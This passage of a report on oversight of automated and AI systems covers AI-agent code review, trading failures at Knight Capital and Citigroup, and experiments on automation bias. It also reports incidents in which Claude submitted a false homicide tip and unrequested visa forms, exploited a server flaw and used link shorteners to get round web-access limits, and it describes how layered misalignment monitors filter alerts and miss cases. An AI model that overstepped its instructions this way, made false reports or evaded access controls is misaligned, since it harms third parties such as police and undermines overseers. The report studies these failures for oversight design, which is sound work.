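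A long discussion does not prove that people reviewed the code carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than people's pull requests did. But software writes some of those comments, and automated reviewers appear more often on agents' pull requests. The people involved are often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently.

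Agents' pull requests also merge faster than people's, even though they attract more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds a lower median time to merge in every month it covers. This may be because developers give agents small, well-defined jobs. Selection could also explain it, since only merged pull requests have a time to merge and people accept agents' work less often. If reviewers reject or abandon the difficult cases, the rest will look quick. Time to merge also doesn't measure effort, since a pull request can wait three days and then be reviewed in five minutes.

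The growing volume of code is probably a bigger problem than the extra review rounds. Suppose a team that handles 20 human pull requests a day starts to receive another 20 from agents, each needing 11.8% more rounds than a human one. Total review rounds rise by 112%, so the same reviewers working the same hours have less than half as much time for each round.

### Counting the bugs that reviewers miss

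The numbers of rejected and reverted pull requests are poor measures of how many errors reviewers caught and missed. Ehsani and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, sorted rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests broke. In the last group, software had found the problem before any person needed to.

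Reverts don't reliably indicate bad code, because teams also undo good code when they redesign a product. This is partly why *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) doesn't use reverts as a main outcome. Many bugs also never lead to a revert, because a developer writes a fix instead.

*Who Finishes the Job?* looks for those fixes instead. It compares how often merged pull requests from agents and from people later need a fix, and uses human checks and an AI model to confirm each candidate fix. This is a better measure of what reviewers missed, although it still doesn't count bugs that nobody has noticed.

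The same paper cites Rahman and Shihab, who tracked how long code survives before someone changes it. Developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. That doesn't necessarily mean agents' code has more bugs. If developers make 20 changes to a body of agent code and 30 to a similar body of human code, and 12 of the changes to each are corrections, both had the same number of known bugs, and the human code got more new features. Developers may also change agents' code less because it is used less, in which case its bugs would take longer to appear.

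A team could measure the catch rate directly by planting bugs. To compare early with late review, it would also have to ask other reviewers to find the same bugs in a running test version. Later evidence such as error reports might help these reviewers, but so might just knowing that something had gone wrong.

### A false murder tip from a test

Some mistakes by agents never appear in a pull request because the agent's task is to act on a website. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company considered the real-world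 impact minimal.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page didn't contain a description of the perpetrator.

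Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive". It hadn't ruled out submitting forms in general, presumably because most forms are harmless and nobody anticipated this one. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the tip |
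|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in old test logs and stops the test | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 8 | Officers meet Anthropic, then find the tip in their records | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

If stopping the test counts as the human decision, the oversight latency was 72 days. The police had to wait another nine days before they could correct their records. Anthropic says it notified them as soon as it finished its technical review. It may well have needed nine days to understand why Claude had submitted the form. But the police needed only the tip's date and text to find and discard it, and Anthropic could have provided both in an early phone call.

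The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement carried in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also objected that the AI had presented made-up information as though it came from a person who knew something about a homicide.

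A spam filter caught the notification email, and the tip never reached investigators. The department credited its human-review safeguards, although by its own account no person had reviewed the tip. The claim still makes some sense, because the department's process requires someone to vet a tip before passing it on, so an unread tip is not forwarded. If the process had forwarded tips automatically and let officers withdraw bad ones later, someone would have had to notice the problem and withdraw the tip.

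The objection to the delay is still reasonable, because Anthropic couldn't have known that the filter would work. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a correction after 81 days would have saved them little of that work. During the delay, the tip also stayed in the records of a real case, where someone might later have mistaken it for a genuine sighting.

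The delay also left time for similar mistakes. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when Anthropic discovered them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the company had reviewed the May application or the July tip within a few days and then blocked form submissions in all its tests, it could have prevented the August applications.

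In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway, expecting another confirmation page. To follow the instruction, Claude had to identify which click was final, which is hard on an unfamiliar website.

When Anthropic found the tip, it ended the test that led to it and added a validation step for future tests. It has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to reduce "persistence", its term for working around an obstacle when the model should stop. Turning off internet access is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if the model misunderstands its instructions. But tests on copies of websites may miss problems that occur only on real ones.

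### Searching the logs

Anthropic found the tip because it had begun searching old test logs in July. According to Novaknown, it started with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk ones, including the random-website task, until last. That order makes sense, but it means errors in tests the company wrongly considers safe will go unnoticed longest.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. The scan missed some transcripts of other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR,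 and found a fourth case from about seven months earlier, in January.

It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need roughly 77 working years, so human review of all of them was not an option. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious.

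Nineteen days after publishing this result, Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip. The two findings don't conflict, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in. But a search that finds nothing is evidence only about the kind of problem it was designed to find.

Anthropic has also moved some of this checking earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That should stop a repeat of the cybersecurity incidents much sooner than a log search would. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because the random-website test was supposed to have internet access.

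OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated checks: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after these checks. The company now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

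An example with invented numbers shows why a company would put so many layers before a person. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day and seriously misbehave in ten of them. A first monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the good ones. People would then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real, and would soon expect every alert to be false. If a second monitor filters out 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people would receive about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real.

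They can investigate 18 alerts properly. However, the second monitor lowers the overall catch rate to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and adds some delay. Each further layer that can dismiss an alert has the same two effects. The company therefore needs to audit some of the sessions that no layer flagged, as it would audit X-rays that an AI had cleared. OpenAI's programme includes audits of current internal traffic, as well as tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

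Human review can also be slow even when coverage is complete. If a monitor flags a session after ten minutes but the person on duty reads the alert the next morning, the oversight latency is most of a night. That may be soon enough to revert a code change or restore a database from a backup, but it will usually be too late for a message or a payment, unless software stopped the action first.

The companies' own tests aren't enough to show how well the monitoring works. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside study, reported several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's system as it stood in July.

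## Trading: losses in minutes and checks at every speed

Trading firms can't have a person approve every share order, because their software may send thousands of orders a second. Instead, they set limits in advance, monitor the software and keep a way to stop it. Regulators have investigated two expensive failures of these safeguards and published almost minute-by-minute accounts of them. Neither failure involved AI. One began with old code on a single server, and the other began when someone typed a number into the wrong box.

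### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made trades by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets.

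The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was supposed to stop once the small orders had filled the original. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the step that counted the shares already traded but did not retest Power Peg. If the function ever ran again, it would keep sending orders after the original was filled.

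In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

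Knight had plenty of time to find the mistake before then. Installation began on July 27, and the SEC says that a simple double-check could have prevented the failure. Starting at 8:01 on the morning of the failure, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

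Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Technicians searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

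The fault was therefore detected fairly quickly, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and attempting repairs that failed. Knight had no procedure that told technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

The $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

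The loss almost certainly didn't build up evenly, though. The failed repair added seven more faulty servers, so orders may well have gone out faster later. A position twice as large can also cost more than twice as much to close, because selling a lot of shares at once pushes their price down. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The loss came when it closed these positions, as Popper (2012) reported in The New York Times. If the positions grew steadily and the loss rose with the square of their size, a stop after five minutes would have cut the loss to 1/81 of the total, or about $6 million.

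But the first minutes after the market opens are usually among the busiest of the day. If half of the loss came from trades in the first five minutes, stopping then would have saved only the other $230 million.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than a person could. Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace, the account passed that limit in less than a second. Such a low limit might have interrupted normal trading too often, but even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds, at a loss of roughly $14 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

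The damage continued after the orders stopped. Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had made customers and trading partners lose confidence in it and had threatened its ability to operate. Within a week it raised $400 million from other firms by selling them stock convertible into about 267 million shares.

Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many of the trades, but nearly all of them stood. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. In those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a certain price. Wizzard Software's shares reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, and the cut-off was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

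### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

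The trader then missed the mistake three times. The first check was a field that normally shows the basket's total value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator involved, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click. Finally, a confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

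This resembles the approval fatigue of developers who click through permission prompts, but the design of the warnings was also at fault. The one warning that should have shown the basket's total value instead showed a message that the value couldn't be calculated for lack of market data.

Automatic blocks prevented most of the damage.

| Stage | What the software stopped | Value still able to trade |
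|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | Nothing yet | $444 billion |
| Order entry | 58 orders that were too large | $196 billion |
| Arrival in the trading system | 7 orders, because of missing data or closed markets | $189 billion |
| During trading | 242 orders, suspended by four separate controls | $24.6 billion |

The software stopped more than 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

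The selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07, the trader looked at a screen showing the desk's exposure to the market, expecting about $1.1 billion. It showed minus $800 million and was falling fast. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the orders had been running for almost 14 minutes, including up to three and a half minutes after the trader saw that something was wrong.

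The same person who missed the error three times beforehand caught it after seeing its effect. This late review still prevented most of the sales, because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread them over the whole day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion before the cancellation, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If it had tried to sell everything at once, there would have been almost no time to correct the error.

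Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The people monitoring the trading didn't help stop the order. The usual monitoring desk was on leave and had passed its duties to another team eight minutes before the order. The software sent that team 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, and nobody escalated them. While the market fell, the team phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring group used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The group emailed the first team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

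Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value, which was $4 billion by the time of the error. The same block in London would have stopped the whole basket. London only limited each order to $2 billion, so 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion without breaching the limit. Another control suspended trading in a share after a large price move. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began and didn't review the change for two years. After the error, Citigroup took four days to restore the 5% threshold and 11 days to add the basket block in London.

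### Controls by speed in the European Union

EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that work at several speeds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists these controls in detail.

| When it works | Control | Errors it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new version runs | Tests and approval by a designated person | Faulty code | Faults that appear only in live trading |
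| Before an order leaves | Automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Typing mistakes and runaway orders | Wrong orders of normal size |
| Within five seconds of an event | Alerts to the trader and to independent risk staff | Unexpected trading and breached limits | Anything staff don't respond to |
| When someone decides to stop | A kill function that cancels open orders | Faults already under way | Trades already completed |
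| By the next trading day | Surveillance alerts | Signs of market manipulation | Losses that build up in minutes |

The regulation requires human approval at the stages where people have time to give it. A person must authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update, and someone must review each material change to the live system before it takes effect. Knight's unfinished installation is the kind of mistake such a review could find, if the reviewer checks what is on the servers as well as the new code.

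Orders then pass through automatic limits. One, a *throttle*, counts how often a strategy repeats and disables the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee turns it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, the throttle changes a system that people can only interrupt into one that needs a person to continue. A throttle on repeated orders could have stopped Knight's eighth server within seconds.

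If a firm wants to send an order that the limits have blocked, its risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This requires a second review, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss the soft warnings alone.

The regulation sets a five-second deadline for alerts but requires firms only to act "as soon as possible" after one. At Knight's average rate of loss, each five seconds cost about $850,000. But faster alerts would hardly have shortened the delay at Knight or Citigroup, because most of it came after the software had already produced the relevant information. At Citigroup, the alerts came almost at once, and the cancellation took nearly 14 minutes.

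### When to use a kill function

Under the EU regulation, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, so that it can stop one part of the business and leave the rest running. Six weeks after his firm's failure, Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, likewise said a kill switch shouldn't shut down a whole firm over a problem in one trading area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

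That is reasonable if staff know which area is at fault. Knight's staff didn't, so in practice they had to choose between a broad stop and more searching. Suppose finding the fault would take another ten minutes, a real fault would cost $100 million in that time, and an unnecessary stop would cost $1 million in lost business. Stopping first is better if the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. Few firms could estimate that chance during an incident, so they should decide beforehand how large an unexplained position has to be before someone stops trading.

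Stopping also has risks, because it leaves the firm with its existing positions and perhaps without the system it would normally use to close them. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

Next-day surveillance would have been too late to stop either failure, but it is well suited to detecting market manipulation. For example, a trader may place large orders to create a false impression of demand, then cancel them before anyone can accept them. Each order looks ordinary on its own, and the pattern becomes clear only when software replays many of them. By then other investors have lost money, but the firm can still report the trader and prevent a repeat.

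### The American rules

The United States already required automatic limits when Knight failed. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule leaves more of the design to the broker than the EU regulation does, which names each type of limit and sets the five-second deadline.

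Knight's compliance department had checked the firm's controls against the rule and judged them good enough. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

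Brokers still set some capital limits for trading desks unreasonably, according to *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers. The document also mentions the need to ensure that temporary changes to limits are reversed, which Citigroup failed to do in London.

Exchanges add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the broker by pausing trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. According to the SEC (2011), the exchanges introduced these pauses after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and extended them to all remaining exchange-listed shares in August 2011. Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?* reports that Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair at the time, said the pauses had helped to limit the effect of Knight's orders.

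A pause protects the market better than it protects the firm, because it responds to the price of one stock. Knight's orders covered 154 stocks. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A firm can lose a great deal in the others without any price moving far enough to trigger a pause, and only the firm's own limits take account of its total position.

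### Why cancelling a trade is only a partial reversal

American exchanges can cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous", but the time limits are short. Under Nasdaq's rule (Nasdaq, 2022), a firm normally has to complain within 30 minutes of the trade. The exchange generally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest by the opening of the next trading day. A firm that complained only at the end of a 45-minute fault would be too late to challenge trades from the first 15 minutes, unless an exception applied or the exchange acted on its own.

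The price must also be far enough from normal. Where the rule applies during market hours, the threshold is 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. If an error affects 20 or more stocks within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, which makes the largest errors the hardest to reverse. Nasdaq explains that these errors involve so many trades that the market may need to know immediately which ones are final. Wizzard's cut-off price of $4.68 is 30% above $3.60, so the NYSE probably applied the same threshold to Knight's trades.

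The exchange can't reverse what other people did because of the trade. Suppose a share normally costs $10, and a faulty program sells so many that the price falls to $6.95. Another trader buys 10,000 shares at that price and sells them a minute later at $7.10, for a profit of $1,500. If the exchange cancels all trades at least 30% below $10, it cancels her purchase but not her sale, so she has to deliver 10,000 shares she doesn't own. If the price has returned to $10, buying them costs $100,000, and she received only $71,000, so the cancellation has moved $29,000 of the loss onto her even though she did nothing wrong.

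Hedging creates the same problem. A firm that buys shares from the faulty program may immediately sell a related index contract to protect itself against a fall. If the exchange then cancels the share purchase, the firm still has the hedge but no longer has the shares it was meant to protect. Other investors may have traded with each other at the false price, and cancelling the program's trades doesn't help them.

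Uncertainty about cancellation can also make a crash worse. Buyers can slow a crash, but they have less reason to buy if the exchange may later cancel the purchase. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), exchanges chose a 60% threshold for cancelling trades after the flash crash, in a process that market participants found unclear. Fixed thresholds reduce this uncertainty but leave many mistaken trades in place.

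Joyce thought the rules were too strict on firms like his. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he told the Los Angeles Times. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports her answer that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. Her view is more convincing, because a firm that can pass its losses to others has less reason to check its eighth server. Their dispute was about who should bear the loss, which would be the same size either way.

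Exchanges now rely mainly on preventing bad trades. Since 2013, *price bands* have stopped most American shares from trading too far from their recent price during market hours. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), Nasdaq argued that the bands protect better than cancellation because they can stop a bad trade from happening. Trades inside the bands now stand, with a few exceptions. Exchanges can still cancel trades made before or after market hours, or when the bands aren't in force. The NYSE did so in January 2023 after a fault at the opening of trading, The Edge Singapore reported.

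### What changes when an AI model decides

Knight's router and Citigroup's selling algorithm followed fixed instructions, so programmers could read the code afterwards and explain its behaviour. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no line of code that explains a particular decision, and its behaviour can change each time the firm retrains it.

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gave its view of how existing EU rules apply to such models. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes firms that use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA says firms should account for the risks of these signals when they design their limits, and should treat retraining a model as a material change that calls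 for new tests. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any of an order's details, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out. Software that only points out an opportunity to a trader falls outside the definition, as long as an algorithm doesn't then carry out the trade. A firm that adds human approval to an AI trading system must therefore still have the automatic limits, a requirement that seems wise after Citigroup's 711 warnings.

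Several of ESMA's other recommendations would have helped in the two earlier failures. Traders should not be able to override a hard block themselves, even with someone else's consent. Overriding a soft block should require real effort, such as re-entering the order's details, which might have led Citigroup's trader to notice the entry in the wrong box. Firms should also check that the small orders created from one large order don't add up to more than the large order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

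The briefing isn't binding. ESMA (2026) presents it as a tool to help national regulators supervise firms consistently. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which don't currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

Automatic limits can stop a $2 billion sale equally well whether it came from a typing mistake or a neural network. They are much less useful against a model that makes bad decisions of normal size. Suppose a language model confuses two companies with similar names and buys $500,000 of the wrong one every half hour. A limit on order size that allows normal trades wouldn't stop it, and the price might barely move. The model would buy $6.5 million of shares in a 6.5-hour trading day, and the loss would be only a fraction of that.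 A person who compared the firm's positions with its intended strategy that afternoon could still sell the shares at a modest cost.

It would be more dangerous if many firms used similar models and made the same mistake together. Each firm could stay within its own limits while their combined orders moved the market, and no firm's risk staff would see the whole pattern. Price moves would still trigger trading pauses, regardless of who was trading.

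AI also makes it harder to find the cause of a fault while the market is open. Knight's technicians failed to find the fault in their system in time, even though it was in ordinary code on a known set of servers. A trained model may contain no comparable fault, and restoring the previous version may not help if the problem lies in unusual market data. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but a full explanation may take days. A firm that uses such a model should therefore let staff stop it based on its positions alone, without waiting for an explanation.

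## Experiments on when reviewers judge well

Citigroup's trader missed the same error three times before the order went out and caught it about ten minutes into the selling. The delay may have helped, but so may the screen, which showed the desk's exposure plainly. The earlier warnings were hard to read. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people review the same AI outputs after different delays, but no published study appears to have done this. Researchers have tested parts of the question, such as how well people check AI advice in a hurry and how quickly they can take over from a machine.

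### Checking AI advice in a hurry

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The experts relied more on the AI under a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This may have been justified, because the AI reduced their average error under the countdown from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2.

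Oversight depends more on what happens when the AI is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert first put an image on the correct side of the 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much that, with 19 cases on each side, the gap could easily be chance. Some experts might also have changed their answers without any AI, since people who estimate by eye often give a different estimate two weeks later.

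A larger study had a similar result. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then decided again. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and they changed their minds more often after two seconds than after ten.

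When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% after two seconds and by 31% after ten. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The faces also disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants, unlike most reviewers of AI outputs, could not look again.

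Time pressure may also have lasting effects. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with AI recommendations. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure accepted more wrong recommendations when they saw them before answering. In another, with 159 people, those who had worked against a timer behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. If this also happens at work, reviewers who learn to skim when they are busy may keep doing so when they have more time.

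### Making reviewers wait or decide first

One way to prevent skimming is to stop people from moving on too soon. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people saw an AI's prediction of whether each student would pass a course and made their own. They had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each student. The researchers planted errors in the AI's predictions for cases that participants had learned to judge. People disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time after 10 seconds and 67% after 25.

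The extra time made no difference in the other cases. People disagreed with about one in ten of those predictions at every speed, although the paper's accuracy figures imply that a quarter of the predictions were wrong. More time seems to help reviewers catch errors they know enough to recognise, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also found no significant difference in accuracy between an interface that led people to spend 48.5 seconds on a decision and one that led them to spend 28.9.

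Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In a case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

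Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. The number with the right answer fell from 49 of 74 to 32 (43.2%). In the other group, 34.2% were right at the equivalent step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Few people adopted the AI's verdict outright. Many instead chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which contradicted neither the AI nor the witnesses.

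An organisation that asks for a first judgement should therefore keep a record of it. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, a second person can look at the case before the reviewer defers to the AI. This takes extra time, and the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the two cases where the AI in Agudo and colleagues' study was right, people who had seen its assessment did better than those who judged alone.

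Deciding first may bring little benefit when the AI is very accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after making their own assessment of written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. But the trial contained no planted AI errors, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching them.

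The trial also had an unexpected problem with independence. When the AI went second, it received the doctor's answers together with the case and was instructed to analyse the case by itself first. In the transcripts, it appeared to draw on the doctor's answers anyway. Withholding those answers until the AI had finished would have been safer than telling it to ignore them.

Designers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*, because they force people to think before accepting advice. They don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that worked best in earlier research were often the ones people found most frustrating. Many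 developers would probably switch off such a measure in a coding tool if they could.

Delaying advice can also make it useless in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff decided under time pressure whether patients needed brain surgery. Correct advice was due in 306 decisions, but in 103 of them the staff answered and moved on before it appeared.

### Watching for rare faults

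Someone supervising an AI live may watch for hours with almost nothing to correct. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) tested this kind of watching in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. His participants watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

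People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Late review can solve the first problem, because the reviewer doesn't have to sit through the uneventful hours and can read a day's logs in several short sessions. But errors are just as rare in the logs as they were during live monitoring, so the reviewer will still tend to miss them. Software that filters the logs, like OpenAI's monitors, can raise the share of bad cases among those the reviewer sees, but it misses some.

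Tests with planted errors can also overstate how well reviewers perform, because errors are usually rarer in real work. A reviewer who catches 93% of errors when half the cases are bad might catch only 70% in real work. Anthropic's test of permission prompts largely avoided this problem by planting only one dangerous command per session.

### Taking over from a machine

Researchers who study how automated cars hand control back to a person distinguish the time a driver needs to take the wheel from the time she needs to understand the traffic. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. They generally took longer if they had been reading.

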